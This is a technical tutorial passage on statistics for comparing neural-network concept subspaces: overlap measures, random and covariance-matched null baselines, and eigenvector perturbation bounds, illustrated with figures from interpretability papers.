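Projection overlap is a common choice. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) applies it to the directions that a model's weight matrices read from and write to, usually with 50 dimensions. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to pairs of layers in Llama models, with enough dimensions to explain 95% of the variance.

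Other papers report the mean cosine, sometimes under the same name. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning* calls it "overlap" but states that it is not the mean squared cosine. Feucht and colleagues use the mean cosine to compare the subspaces that Llama-3.1-8B uses for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) uses it to compare 11-dimensional subspaces in a small transformer whose residual stream has 128 dimensions. The mean cosine is 0.923 between the subspace that attention writes to and the one that the MLP reads from, and 0.330 between the subspaces that the MLP reads from and writes to.

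A cosine between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the mean cosine is at least as large as the projection overlap. The relative gap is largest for nearly orthogonal directions. At 80 degrees, the cosine is 0.17 and its square is 0.03. If the mean cosine is c, the projection overlap lies between c² and c, and its exact value depends on the individual angles.

Some papers report only the smallest angle. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) use its cosine to score the alignment between the subspaces that a network uses in two environments. The score is 1 if the subspaces share even one direction, however many others differ. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) uses the smallest angle to compare arithmetic concepts in language models, and compares each result with random pairs of subspaces of the same ranks. This is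 a sensible way to test whether two concepts share any direction, but it does not measure how much they share.

At very low rank, reporting only the smallest angle may lose no information. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network, *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) compares a line with a plane, which have only one angle between them. For the other networks in the study, it compares two planes, which have two angles, so the smallest angle is half of the list.

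The median angle is unaffected by the extremes at either end. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, use it to show that models fine-tuned to translate into different languages diverge in their upper layers. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses it to compare layers of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, with subspaces built from sparse autoencoder dictionary vectors that are active on a large share of tokens. As a control, the paper takes 100 rarely active dictionary vectors per layer and finds median angles near 90 degrees. This rules out sharing in most directions, but up to 49 of the 100 could still match exactly.

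With an even number of angles, the median also depends on the software. NumPy averages the two middle values and gives 45 degrees for the half-shared pair. PyTorch's standard median function returns the lower of the two, which is 0 degrees.

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, report both the mean angle and the projection overlap for the text encoder of an image generator, and find nearly the same trends with both. Subspaces for different kinds of unsafe content, such as violence and self-harm, have an average overlap of 0.028, compared with 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. The second overlap is 2.7 times the first, but if all the angles within each pair of subspaces were equal, the overlaps would correspond to 80 and 74 degrees, which look much more alike.

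Grassmann distances from different papers may be on different scales. When comparing 23 language models, Hu and colleagues subtract the distance from a threshold they get by shuffling the data, so a larger number means a closer match. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) divide the distance by the square root of the smaller rank, which gives the root mean square of the angles.

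The division by rank has a large effect in their data, which come from an image-recognition network. One method finds concepts with an average of 74.7 dimensions and an average scaled distance of 0.83. Another finds one-dimensional concepts at right angles to each other, with a scaled distance of 1.57. Without the scaling, a typical pair of the large concepts would be about 7.2 apart and the one-dimensional concepts still 1.57, so the orthogonal concepts would seem much closer together than the overlapping ones.

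The next table converts some of these figures to the projection overlaps consistent with them. For Vielhaben and colleagues, it treats the average distance as the distance for one typical pair.

| Source | Reported figure | Possible projection overlap |
|---|---|---|
| *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, attention to MLP | mean cosine 0.923 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, within the MLP | mean cosine 0.330 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
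| Vielhaben and colleagues, large concepts | scaled Grassmann distance 0.83 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, control | median angle near 90° | 0 to 0.49 |
| Park and colleagues, unsafe categories | projection overlap 0.028 | 0.028 |

The converted values still come from subspaces of different ranks in spaces of different sizes, so the overlap expected by chance differs from case to case.

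*Fisher-IRG* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by reporting four measures: Grassmann distance, a normalised projection distance, the mean cosine, and the cosine similarity of individual basis vectors. Including the last one lets readers see whether a subspace is stable even when its basis is not. But several averages of the same angles may still not show which directions two subspaces share.

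### Choosing a summary, and showing the full list

Each of the four meanings of "shared" calls for a different summary:

| Meaning of "shared" | What to look at | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The same span | largest angle and both ranks | angle near 0°, equal ranks |
| One span inside the other | largest angle and both ranks | angle near 0°, unequal ranks |
| Some directions in common | number of small angles | at least one, but not all |
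| The same arrangement in different spans | positions of the concept's values | a good fit after rotating one set onto the other |

Projection overlap is a reasonable measure of how much of one subspace another captures on average. Only a value close to 1 shows that two spans are the same or that one contains the other. None of the formulas measures arrangement when applied to concept subspaces.

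*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an average overlap of 0.513 between its four-dimensional persona subspaces and describes them as about 45 degrees apart. Its writing-style subspaces have an overlap of 0.801, which it describes as about 25 degrees. These conversions are correct if all four angles in a pair are roughly equal. But the persona average would also be about 0.5 if the subspaces for each pair of domains shared two directions exactly and were orthogonal in the other two. A researcher could then examine and remove the two shared directions in both domains, which would not be possible with a uniform tilt because the subspaces would have no direction in common.

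The same paper tests whether persona is merely a matter of style by comparing an eight-dimensional persona core with an eight-dimensional style core. The overlap is 0.182, and the paper concludes that about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. That is correct as an average, and it is equivalent to sharing about one and a half dimensions out of eight. One persona direction could lie entirely within the style core and another partly within it, or all eight could be about 65 degrees away from it. Removing style would delete at least one persona direction in the first case and only weaken all eight in the second.

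The full list of angles would answer both questions, and for a rank of 4 or 8 it fits on one line. For higher ranks, a plot of the sorted angles shows the same information. The half-shared pair appears as a step from 0 to 90 degrees, and the tilted pair as a flat line at 45. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of several kinds of sycophancy in a language model, plots the angle for each dimension at several layers and counts how many fall into each range. One pair of sycophancy subspaces becomes fully shared by layer 34, while another pair is the least aligned at every layer.

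Readers can compute every formula in the first table from the list of angles, but they cannot recover the list from an average. If they also know the two ranks and the number of dimensions d, they can compare the angles with those between random subspaces.

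## How much two random subspaces overlap

Two random subspaces of a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, but they overlap slightly, and the overlap grows with their rank. In 4,096 dimensions, a projection overlap of 0.06 is more than a hundred times the average for two random planes, but about average for two random subspaces of rank 256. To interpret an overlap score, we therefore need a random-subspace null, the distribution of scores for random pairs of subspaces of the same ranks.

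"At random" usually means that every orientation is equally likely. To draw such a subspace, we fill a d-by-k matrix with independent Gaussian random numbers and compute an orthonormal basis of its columns.

### The average overlap

We start with a line and a random subspace of rank l. Only their relative position matters, so we can fix the subspace as the span of the first l coordinate axes and choose a random unit vector for the line. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The squared cosine of the angle between the line and the subspace is the sum of the first l squares, so its average is l/d.

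A subspace of rank k has k basis vectors, and the sum Σcos² θᵢ over the principal angles equals the sum of their squared cosines with the other subspace. Its average is therefore kl/d. Dividing by k gives the expected projection overlap for two subspaces of equal rank:

expected overlap = k/d.

When the ranks differ, dividing the overlap by the smaller rank gives an expected value of the larger rank divided by d. This holds even if only one subspace is random.

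Bar and Wells (2021), in *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry*, state that the squared cosine of the angle between a random line and an l-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space follows a beta distribution with parameters l/2 and (d − l)/2. For two random lines in 4,096 dimensions, the average squared cosine is 0.00024, and 95% of pairs are more than 88.2 degrees apart.

At higher ranks, the overlap barely varies from one random pair to the next. The k² entries of M = AᵀB behave almost like independent Gaussian variables with variance 1/d, and the overlap is the sum of their squares divided by k. Its standard deviation is about √2/d as long as k is much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 that is 0.00035, so at rank 16 nearly all random pairs have an overlap between 0.003 and 0.005.

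### The spread of the angles

The individual angles vary much more than their average. For small ranks, the largest cosine is close to

(√k + √l) / √d.

The largest cosine is well above the typical one because the first pair of principal vectors is the best match between the two subspaces, and larger subspaces offer more candidates. For equal ranks, a histogram of the cosines is roughly a quarter-circle, highest at 0 and reaching zero at 2√(k/d). The mean of a quarter-circle distribution is 4/(3π) times its radius, so the mean cosine is about 0.85√(k/d).

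For d = 4,096, this gives:

| Rank of both subspaces | Projection overlap | Mean cosine | Largest cosine | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00024 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 89.3° |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 0.053 | 0.125 | 83° |
| 256 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 61° |

The first row uses the beta distribution because the formulas for the spread need more than one angle, and a pair of lines has only one. At rank 256, two unrelated subspaces produce a smallest angle of 61 degrees, so an angle of that size is not evidence of partial sharing.

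### Exact results and a check

Absil, Edelman and Koev (2006), in *On the largest principal angle between random subspaces*, derived exact formulas for the largest angle between two uniformly random subspaces of rank k in d dimensions. The formulas contain a hypergeometric function of a matrix, a kind of infinite series. They imply that for small θ, the probability that the largest angle is below θ is proportional to sin θ to the power k(d − k). For two planes in 4,096 dimensions the power is 8,188, so two random planes will practically never come close to coinciding. For two random subspaces of rank 16 in the same space, the largest angle is typically about 89.9 degrees.

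Aubrun (2021), in *Principal Angles Between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections*, describes the whole list of angles. The proof uses free probability, a theory of how the eigenvalues of large independent random matrices combine. If k, l and d all grow while the ratios α = k/d and β = l/d stay fixed, the list of non-zero angles settles into a fixed distribution, in which cos² θ ranges between

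(√(α(1−β)) − √(β(1−α)))² and (√(α(1−β)) + √(β(1−α)))².

When α and β are small, the square root of the upper limit is close to √α + √β, the earlier formula for the largest cosine. In small spaces, the largest cosine of a typical pair is somewhat below this limit. When α = β = 1/2, the angles are spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, so two random subspaces that each fill half the space have an overlap of 0.5 and some angles close to zero.

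For equal ranks of up to half of d, integrating Aubrun's density gives a mean cosine of

(sin ψ − ψ cos ψ) / (πα), where cos ψ = 1 − 2α.

We can check both formulas for the mean cosine against random baselines that *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* obtained by simulation:

| Rank k | Dimensions d | Simulated mean cosine | 0.85√(k/d) | Aubrun's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 128 | 0.248 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
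| 60 | 194 | 0.487 | 0.472 | 0.488 |
| 89 | 194 | 0.606 | 0.575 | 0.606 |
| 89 | 128 | 0.773 | 0.708 | 0.774 |

The simple formula works well at rank 11 but is too low when the subspaces fill a large part of the space. In the last row, the limit also includes the 50 dimensions that two subspaces of rank 89 must share in a 128-dimensional space.

These baselines change the interpretation of some of the paper's results. The paper studies grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. For one small network, the researchers compared the leading 89 directions of a weight matrix at the onset of generalisation with those at the end of training. The mean cosine was 0.837, only 0.064 above the 0.773 expected by chance.

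Two subspaces can also share some directions when their mean cosine is at the chance level. Networks trained from different random starting points had a mean cosine of 0.466 between their leading 60 directions, slightly below the baseline of 0.487. But on average 5.8 of the 60 directions had a counterpart in the other network with a cosine above 0.9, compared with 1.4 for random subspaces.

### A test on arithmetic concepts

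*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* uses a uniform null to test whether concepts in arithmetic share directions. It covers 108 concepts from two-digit addition and multiplication, such as the carry and the last digit of the answer, in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have d = 4,096. The activations come from the equals sign, at five layers per model.

For each concept, they averaged the activations for each of its values, centred the averages and applied an SVD. They kept the leading directions along which the averages differed more than in 99% of 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. The subspaces had a median rank of 9 and a maximum of 199.

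The paper calls two concepts "superposed" if their smallest principal angle is more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile for 1,000 random pairs of subspaces with the same ranks. It also corrects for testing many pairs. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of pairs met this criterion.

The criterion is easy to meet because it requires only one pair of similar directions. For two subspaces of rank 9, the fifth percentile is about 84 degrees, so the threshold is about 74 degrees, or a cosine of 0.27. If the other eight angles were all 90 degrees, the projection overlap would be 0.008. That is nearly four times the chance value of 0.0022, but more than 99% of each subspace would lie outside the other.

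Many of the concepts must also share directions because they depend on the same digits. In 23 × 17 = 391, the units digits give 3 × 7 = 21, so the answer ends in 1. An answer ends in 1 only when the units product is 1, 21 or 81, so the mean activation for a final digit of 1 is a weighted average of the means for those three products. The same is true for every other final digit, so the means for the final digits lie within the span of the means for the units products. The paper itself attributes the high rates partly to shared digits.

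A later step gives a better idea of how much the subspaces share. For 46 of the concepts, the researchers had listed related concepts in advance. They removed the related concepts' subspaces from the activations and measured how much variance was left in each concept's own subspace. For the most basic quantities, such as the operands, carries and answer digits, this removed 85% to 89% of the variance on average. That is far more sharing than the angle criterion requires, although several related subspaces can together cover a large part of the high-variance directions even without a specific link to the concept.

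The researchers also tested whether the curves formed by a concept's values, such as helices, belonged to that concept. They called a curve "owned" if it fitted better, relative to a plain smooth trend, after they removed the related concepts, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 verdicts across models, layers and settings, 81% were "inherited". None of the 217 verdicts for answer digits and carries was "owned". Removing the curve's directions changed the model's output in 41% of owned cases and 42% of inherited ones, so a subspace shared with a related concept can still affect the output.

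### Why unequal variance makes the uniform null too easy

The uniform null assumes that a concept is equally likely to lie along any direction. But activations are usually anisotropic, meaning their variance differs greatly between directions. Concept subspaces estimated from them tend to lean towards the high-variance directions, so the subspaces of two unrelated concepts can overlap much more than two uniformly random subspaces would.

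To see how much more, suppose that we draw two independent vectors x and y with mean zero and covariance matrix S, and consider the lines they span. The squared cosine between the lines is

(xᵀy)² / (|x|² |y|²).

We can write the numerator as xᵀ(yyᵀ)x. Averaging over y replaces yyᵀ with S, and averaging xᵀSx over x gives tr(S²), where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both |x|² and |y|² have an average of tr S. If the lengths do not vary much, the expected squared cosine is therefore approximately

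tr(S²) / (tr S)².

The inverse of this ratio is called the effective dimension. If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective dimension is m. With equal variance in all 4,096 directions, the expected squared cosine is 1/4,096, or 0.00024, as before. With an effective dimension of 50, the expected squared cosine is 0.02, about 80 times as large.

A single high-variance direction can greatly reduce the effective dimension. If one of 4,096 directions has 10% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the effective dimension is 98. The approximation gives an expected squared cosine of 0.010. The exact value for Gaussian vectors is about 0.008, because their lengths vary more when one direction has much more variance than the others.

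The effect on subspaces is just as large. Suppose all the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions. Two random subspaces of rank 16 have an expected overlap of 16/50 = 0.32 instead of 0.004, and their smallest angle is typically about 25 degrees instead of 83. At rank 9, the smallest angle would be about 45 degrees, so almost any two unrelated concepts would fall below the 74-degree threshold in the arithmetic study.

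The activations in that study were anisotropic. In the addition data, even outside a concept's own subspace, the largest variance in any direction averaged six to eight times what equal-variance noise would produce. Some of the 78% to 91% may therefore reflect directions that most concepts in these models would share, whether or not they have digits in common.

Bar and Wells face a similar problem when testing many variables for correlation. Their null treats each variable as a random vector with one independent coordinate per observation. If the observations depend on one another, this count is too high and the test produces false discoveries, so they replace the count with a smaller effective number estimated from the data.

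### Nulls that match the data

A covariance-matched null replaces the uniform draw with one that has the same covariance as the activations:

1. Collect activations at the layer and token position of interest, and subtract their mean.
2. Multiply each of the n centred activations by an independent standard Gaussian number, add up the results and divide by √n. The resulting vector is a random draw with exactly the covariance of the data, so there is no need to compute the d-by-d covariance matrix.
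3. Repeat step 2 until there are k vectors, and compute an orthonormal basis of their span.
4. Draw the second subspace in the same way, with its own rank. If it comes from another layer or context, use the activations from there.
5. Compute the same overlap score as for the real subspaces.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about a thousand times, and find the share of random scores that are at least as high as the real one.

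When the two covariance matrices differ, the expected squared cosine between two random lines is about tr(S₁S₂) / (tr S₁ · tr S₂). This value is high when the same directions have high variance under both matrices. Neuroscientists have used this kind of null on recordings from motor cortex.

This null can also be too strict. If the concept itself accounts for much of the variance, the random subspaces will tend to lie close to the concept's directions. Subtracting the mean for each value of the concept before step 2 avoids this. Even then, a score at the level of this null doesn't mean that the subspaces are separate, because they may share high-variance directions that most other concepts at that layer also use.

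A second kind of null randomly reassigns the labels, such as weekdays, among the prompts and then repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of rank. The shuffled subspaces come from the same sample size, preprocessing and estimation method as the real ones, so they reproduce any overlap that those choices create. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* shuffles labels to choose the rank of each subspace, but its test for superposition uses uniformly random subspaces.

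If the activations at two layers come from the same prompts, the shuffled labels should be the same at both layers. The two estimated subspaces then reflect the same meaningless grouping of prompts, and they can overlap considerably because much of the residual stream carries over from one layer to the next. Shuffling the labels separately at each layer would remove this source of overlap and make the null too easy to exceed.

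Shuffled labels can't reproduce overlap that comes from real but irrelevant structure. Weekdays and months may share directions because both are capitalised English words that appear in dates. To help detect this, a researcher can estimate subspaces for unrelated concepts, such as colours and metals, using the same number of values, prompts and dimensions, and measure how much each overlaps with the weekday subspace. If months overlap with weekdays more than most of these concepts do, the extra overlap is more likely to be specific to the calendar. Comparing weekdays with public holidays would be a much stricter test than comparing them with metals.

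### Above chance and largely shared

An overlap can be far above chance and still be very small. At rank 16 in 4,096 dimensions, a score of 0.006 is six standard deviations above the uniform null, but on average 99.4% of each subspace lies outside the other.

Ratios to chance, which the study of persona subspaces reports, can also mislead. An overlap of 0.1 at rank 16 is 26 times the uniform expectation. If the variance were spread evenly over only 50 directions, the same overlap would be less than a third of that expected by chance.

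One way to express the size of the effect is to rescale the score as

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical subspaces. The grokking study's mean cosine of 0.837 becomes 0.28 on this scale. For the small transformer in the same study, the 0.923 between attention and the MLP becomes 0.90, and the 0.330 within the MLP becomes 0.11.

A large overlap may still be unrelated to the phenomenon under study. In transformers that memorised their training data but never generalised, the attention and MLP subspaces had a mean cosine of 0.84 to 0.95, about the same as in those that did generalise. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* therefore does not treat this alignment as a sign of grokking.

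Another way to measure how much two subspaces overlap is to count the principal angles that fall below a chance threshold. In *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces*, Ackerman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared subspaces from the brain scans, genetic data and behavioural measures of 375 people with those from a second group of 377, most of them close relatives of people in the first. Their threshold was a low percentile of the angles between a fixed subspace and random unit vectors. For brain connectivity, 137 of 156 angles were below the threshold, and for genetics, 69 of 98 were.

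This threshold is too generous for principal angles because principal vectors, unlike random unit vectors, are chosen to match as closely as possible. For two random subspaces of rank 27 in a space of several thousand dimensions, more than a quarter of the principal angles would fall below a fifth-percentile threshold. The 88% for brain connectivity is well above that share, but a single angle below the threshold is weak evidence of overlap. Ackerman and colleagues warn that similar subspaces can have large principal angles in high dimensions, so an angle above the threshold does not prove that a direction is absent from the other subspace.

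## How far an estimated subspace can stray from the true one

A random-subspace null describes unrelated subspaces. At the other extreme, a concept may occupy exactly the same subspace at two layers. The measured overlap is still below 1, because each estimate comes from a limited number of prompts and tilts away from the true subspace. Perturbation theory, which studies how eigenvectors respond to small changes in a matrix, gives upper limits on the tilt.

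### Why nearly equal eigenvalues cause trouble

*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-by-two matrix to show that a small error in a matrix can turn its leading eigenvector by a large angle. With numbers filled in, the true covariance matrix has rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99), and the estimate has rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1). Each entry is off by only 0.01, but the leading eigenvector turns 45 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71).

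The true variance along a direction at angle φ from the first axis is 1.01 − 0.02 sin² φ. Turning by 45 degrees therefore lowers the variance by only 0.01, and an error of that size is enough to make the wrong direction appear to have the most variance. If the true eigenvalues were 1.5 and 0.5, the same turn would lower the variance by 0.5, and the same error would turn the eigenvector by only 0.6 degrees.

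The eigengap is the difference between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. It is 0.02 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### The Davis–Kahan theorem

Let S be the true covariance matrix of the activations and Ŝ the one computed from a sample. Their eigenvalues, in decreasing order, are λ₁, λ₂, … and λ̂₁, λ̂₂, …. The k leading eigenvectors of each matrix span a subspace, and θₖ is the largest principal angle between the two subspaces. The error matrix is E = Ŝ − S, and its norm ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.

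Chandler Davis and William Kahan published their theorem in 1970. For leading eigenvectors, it gives

sin θₖ ≤ ‖E‖ / (λₖ − λ̂ₖ₊₁),

as long as the denominator is positive. In the two-by-two example, ‖E‖ is 0.0141 and the denominator is 1.01 − 0.99 = 0.02. The bound is 0.707, which is exactly the sine of 45 degrees.

The denominator mixes a true eigenvalue with an estimated one, which is awkward for anyone who wants a guarantee before collecting data. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, replace it with the true eigengap, at the price of a factor of 2. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states their result for the largest angle:

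sin θₖ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

The factor of 2 comes from Weyl's inequality, which bounds the change in each eigenvalue by ‖E‖. If ‖E‖ is at most half the eigengap, the mixed denominator is at least half the eigengap, and the new bound follows from the old one. If ‖E‖ is larger, the new bound exceeds 1 and holds for any angle.

The original version in Yu and colleagues limits the chordal distance:

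√(Σsin² θᵢ) ≤ 2√k ‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

Since the squared chordal distance is k(1 − overlap), squaring both sides and dividing by k gives a limit on projection overlap:

overlap ≥ 1 − (2‖E‖ / eigengap)².

If the error norm is a tenth of the eigengap, the estimated and true subspaces have an overlap of at least 0.96, and the largest principal angle between them is at most 11.5 degrees.

An error only slightly larger than half the eigengap can make the estimated subspace orthogonal to the true one. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the true variances along two axes are 3 and 1, and the estimated variances are just under 2 and exactly 2. The eigengap is 2 and the error norm is barely above 1, yet the leading eigenvector switches from the first axis to the second. *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (2026) uses the same threshold, treating the subspace as unidentifiable at a given precision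 if the estimation error divided by the eigengap is 1/2 or more.

Only the eigengap at the edge of the subspace matters. If we add a third direction with variance 0.2 to the first example and keep two dimensions, the eigenvectors within the plane can still turn by 45 degrees, but the plane itself has an eigengap of 0.79 and hardly moves. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) describes a similar case in its theory of word vectors for organisms. The third and fourth principal components separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and they have equal eigenvalues. Noise can mix these two components freely, but the plane they span is well defined. Keeping three components instead of four would cut between equal eigenvalues, where the bound gives no guarantee.

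### How much data a covariance matrix needs

Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, combine the Davis–Kahan theorem with a standard estimate of ‖E‖. For N independent examples, the average chordal distance is at most of the order of

√k · (λ₁ / eigengap) · (√(R/N) + R/N),

where R, the effective rank, is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. This is not the same as the effective dimension used for random subspaces, although both are small when a few directions dominate.

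Subedi and colleagues tested the pattern on BERT-base, an older language model with d = 768. They estimated subspaces from small samples of news articles and film reviews and compared each with a reference subspace from the full training set. The error was stable for large samples but grew rapidly below about 77 examples, a tenth of the number of dimensions. They caution that this threshold depends on the eigenvalues and the sampling, so it isn't a general rule.

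The formula itself allows for much larger errors. The eight leading components held 38% to 46% of the variance, so the largest held at least 4.75%, and the effective rank was at most 21. With an effective rank of 20 and an eigengap one tenth the size of λ₁, the formula drops below its trivial maximum of √k only at about 2,400 examples. This figure ignores the formula's unspecified constant.

### Wedin's theorem and a table of class means

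When researchers estimate a concept subspace from the mean activation for each value, the means form a rectangular matrix with one row per value and one column per activation coordinate. The concept subspace is the span of its leading right singular vectors. Wedin extended the Davis–Kahan theorem to such matrices in 1972. Chen and colleagues prove a version that implies

sin θₖ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖),

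where σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are the last singular value kept and the first one dropped in the true matrix. E is now the error in the matrix of means, and the bound applies whenever the denominator is positive.

Take the twelve months, with 50 prompts for each and d = 4,096. Suppose that every coordinate of every activation varies independently around its month's true mean with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 50 prompts reduces this to 1/√50, or 0.141. As Wang (2024), in *Analysis of Singular Subspaces under Random Perturbations*, notes, the norm of an N-by-n matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers is about √N + √n. The error norm is therefore about

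(√4096 + √12) / √50 = 67.5 / 7.07 ≈ 9.5.

Subtracting the overall mean hardly changes this.

The bound is below 1 only if the gap in singular values is more than about 19, which is twice the error norm. If the months lie evenly around a circle, both non-zero singular values are √6 times its radius, so the radius has to exceed 7.8. For comparison, the noise in each month's mean has a length of about 9. With a gap of 19, guaranteeing that the estimated plane is within 10 degrees of the true one would take about 570 prompts per month.

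The guarantee also depends on what the researcher knows. Wedin's original theorem uses one true and one observed singular value in the denominator, which can make the bound much tighter. If the true singular values are 30, 30 and then zeros, the second observed value with this much noise is typically about 31.3 and the third about 9.5.

| What the researcher knows | Bound on sin θ₂ | Largest angle |
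|---|---|---|
| True second and third values: 30 and 0 | 9.5 / (30 − 9.5) | 28° |
| Observed second value and true third value: 31.3 and 0 | 9.5 / 31.3 | 18° |
| Observed second and third values: 31.3 and 9.5 | 9.5 / (31.3 − 9.5 − 9.5) | 51° |

The last row is the realistic one, and it is valid because Wedin's theorem also holds with the true and observed matrices swapped. The second row requires certainty that the true means lie exactly in a plane.

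### Why the activation side is harder to estimate

A matrix of class means for the 12 months has a right and a left singular subspace. The right one is the concept subspace and lies in the 4,096-dimensional activation space. The left one lies in a 12-dimensional space with one axis per month and describes how the months are arranged relative to each other. Wedin's theorem gives the same bound for both, although noise affects them very differently.

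Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, derive a separate bound for each side. They split the noise into blocks according to whether it falls inside or outside the true subspaces. Two of the blocks cause most of the tilt:

- z₁₂ is the norm of the noise that lies inside the left subspace but outside the right one. In the example, this block is 2 by 4,094, and its norm is about 9.2.
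- z₂₁ is the norm of the noise that lies outside the left subspace but inside the right one. This block is 10 by 2, and its norm is about 0.65.

Let α be the smallest singular value of the observed matrix when restricted to the two true subspaces, and β the largest when restricted to the directions outside both. The bounds are

right side: sin θₖ ≤ (αz₁₂ + βz₂₁) / (α² − β² − m)

left side: sin θₖ ≤ (αz₂₁ + βz₁₂) / (α² − β² − m),

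where m is the smaller of z₁₂² and z₂₁², and the denominator must be positive. For true singular values of 30, α is about 30 and β about 9.5. The plane in activation space can then be off by up to 21 degrees, but the arrangement of the months by only 8.

The concept subspace is harder to estimate than the arrangement of the months because it can tilt toward any of the other 4,094 directions, while the arrangement can go wrong in only ten. The noise along each of the 4,094 directions is small, but the combined effect is large.

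Cai and Zhang found the same imbalance in simulations. In 1,000-by-20 matrices with five equal singular values of 30 and unit noise in every entry, the squared sine of the largest angle averaged 0.58 on the side with 1,000 dimensions (equivalent to an angle of about 50 degrees) and 0.07 on the side with 20 (about 15 degrees).

They also prove that, for some signal strengths, no method can reliably estimate the long side even though an ordinary SVD recovers the short one. For the table of months, this happens when the singular values are well above 2 and well below 9. A plot of the twelve means on their first two principal components shows the left singular vectors, scaled by the singular values. The plot can therefore show a clean, correctly ordered circle even if the plane that PCA found in activation space is far from the true one.

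### Using the bounds in a comparison

Let A and B be the true subspaces for a concept at two layers, both of rank k, and let Â and B̂ be their estimates. Because the largest principal angle obeys the triangle inequality,

angle(Â, B̂) ≤ angle(Â, A) + angle(A, B) + angle(B, B̂).

Rearranging this gives a lower limit on the true difference:

angle(A, B) ≥ angle(Â, B̂) − angle(Â, A) − angle(B, B̂).

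If the observed angle is smaller than the sum of the two possible errors, the lower limit is negative, and we cannot conclude that the subspaces differ. With errors of up to 21 degrees at each layer, any observed angle up to 42 degrees could come from one unchanged plane. At 42 degrees, the projection overlap could be as low as 0.55. An observed angle of 60 degrees would mean that the planes differ by at least 18 degrees.

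By the same argument, a small observed angle doesn't show that two subspaces are identical. If the observed angle is 5 degrees and each estimate may be off by 21 degrees, the true angle could be as large as 47 degrees, and only smaller estimation errors can narrow this range.

The same reasoning works for chordal distance, so it also applies to papers that report only projection overlap. For the four-dimensional persona subspaces, the average overlap of 0.513 corresponds to a chordal distance of 1.40. Two estimates of the same subspace could be that far apart if each were tilted about 20 degrees from it in all four directions. To conclude that persona subspaces differ between domains, a researcher would have to show that the estimation errors are smaller than that tilt.

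The distance between two estimates of the same subspace equals the sum of their errors only if those errors point in opposite directions. Independent errors in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, so the estimates tend to be closer together than that sum.

### What the bounds cannot do

The classical bounds hold for every error matrix of a given norm, including the worst case, so they require a large eigengap to guarantee a small angle. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, calculate that keeping the sine of the largest angle below 0.01 takes an eigengap of about 157 times the error norm. A bound above 1 doesn't show that the estimate is bad. In the example of the months, a singular value of 18 is less than twice the error norm, so the plane would fail the rule from *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?*, but the Cai–Zhang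 bound still limits the angle to about 48 degrees.

Random noise rarely lines up with the directions that would disturb the subspace most, and newer theorems use this fact. Tran and Vu replace most of the dependence on the eigengap with a dependence on the eigenvalue, which is often much larger. Wang proves a similar result for singular subspaces under Gaussian noise. These theorems show how the error scales, but their constants are too large for most practical calculations. When the eigengap is four times the error norm, Tran and Vu's bound improves on the classical one only if the eigenvalue is at least 170 times the error norm. Wang did not try to optimise the constants, and as published, the theorem would cover the months example only if the singular values were above 10,000.

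All of these bounds also require the size of the noise. A researcher can estimate it from the scatter of activations around each class mean, but the total variance is not enough, because the error norm also depends on how that variance is spread across directions. If the same total variance were spread over 50 directions instead of 4,096, the error norm would rise from 9.5 to 13.5, and the gap needed for an informative bound would rise from 19 to 27.

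Uneven noise can also push the estimate in a consistent direction. *Geometric bias in eigenspace perturbation under random heterogeneous noise* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2026) proves this for symmetric matrices whose noise variance differs between rows. A bound based only on ‖E‖ can't separate the systematic part of the error from random scatter. Similarly, noise in class means adds, on average, a multiple of its own covariance matrix to the one that PCA analyses. This leaves the eigenvectors unchanged if the noise has equal variance in every direction, but otherwise they tilt towards the noisier directions. Two estimates from separate prompts will tilt the same way, so their agreement doesn't rule out this bias.

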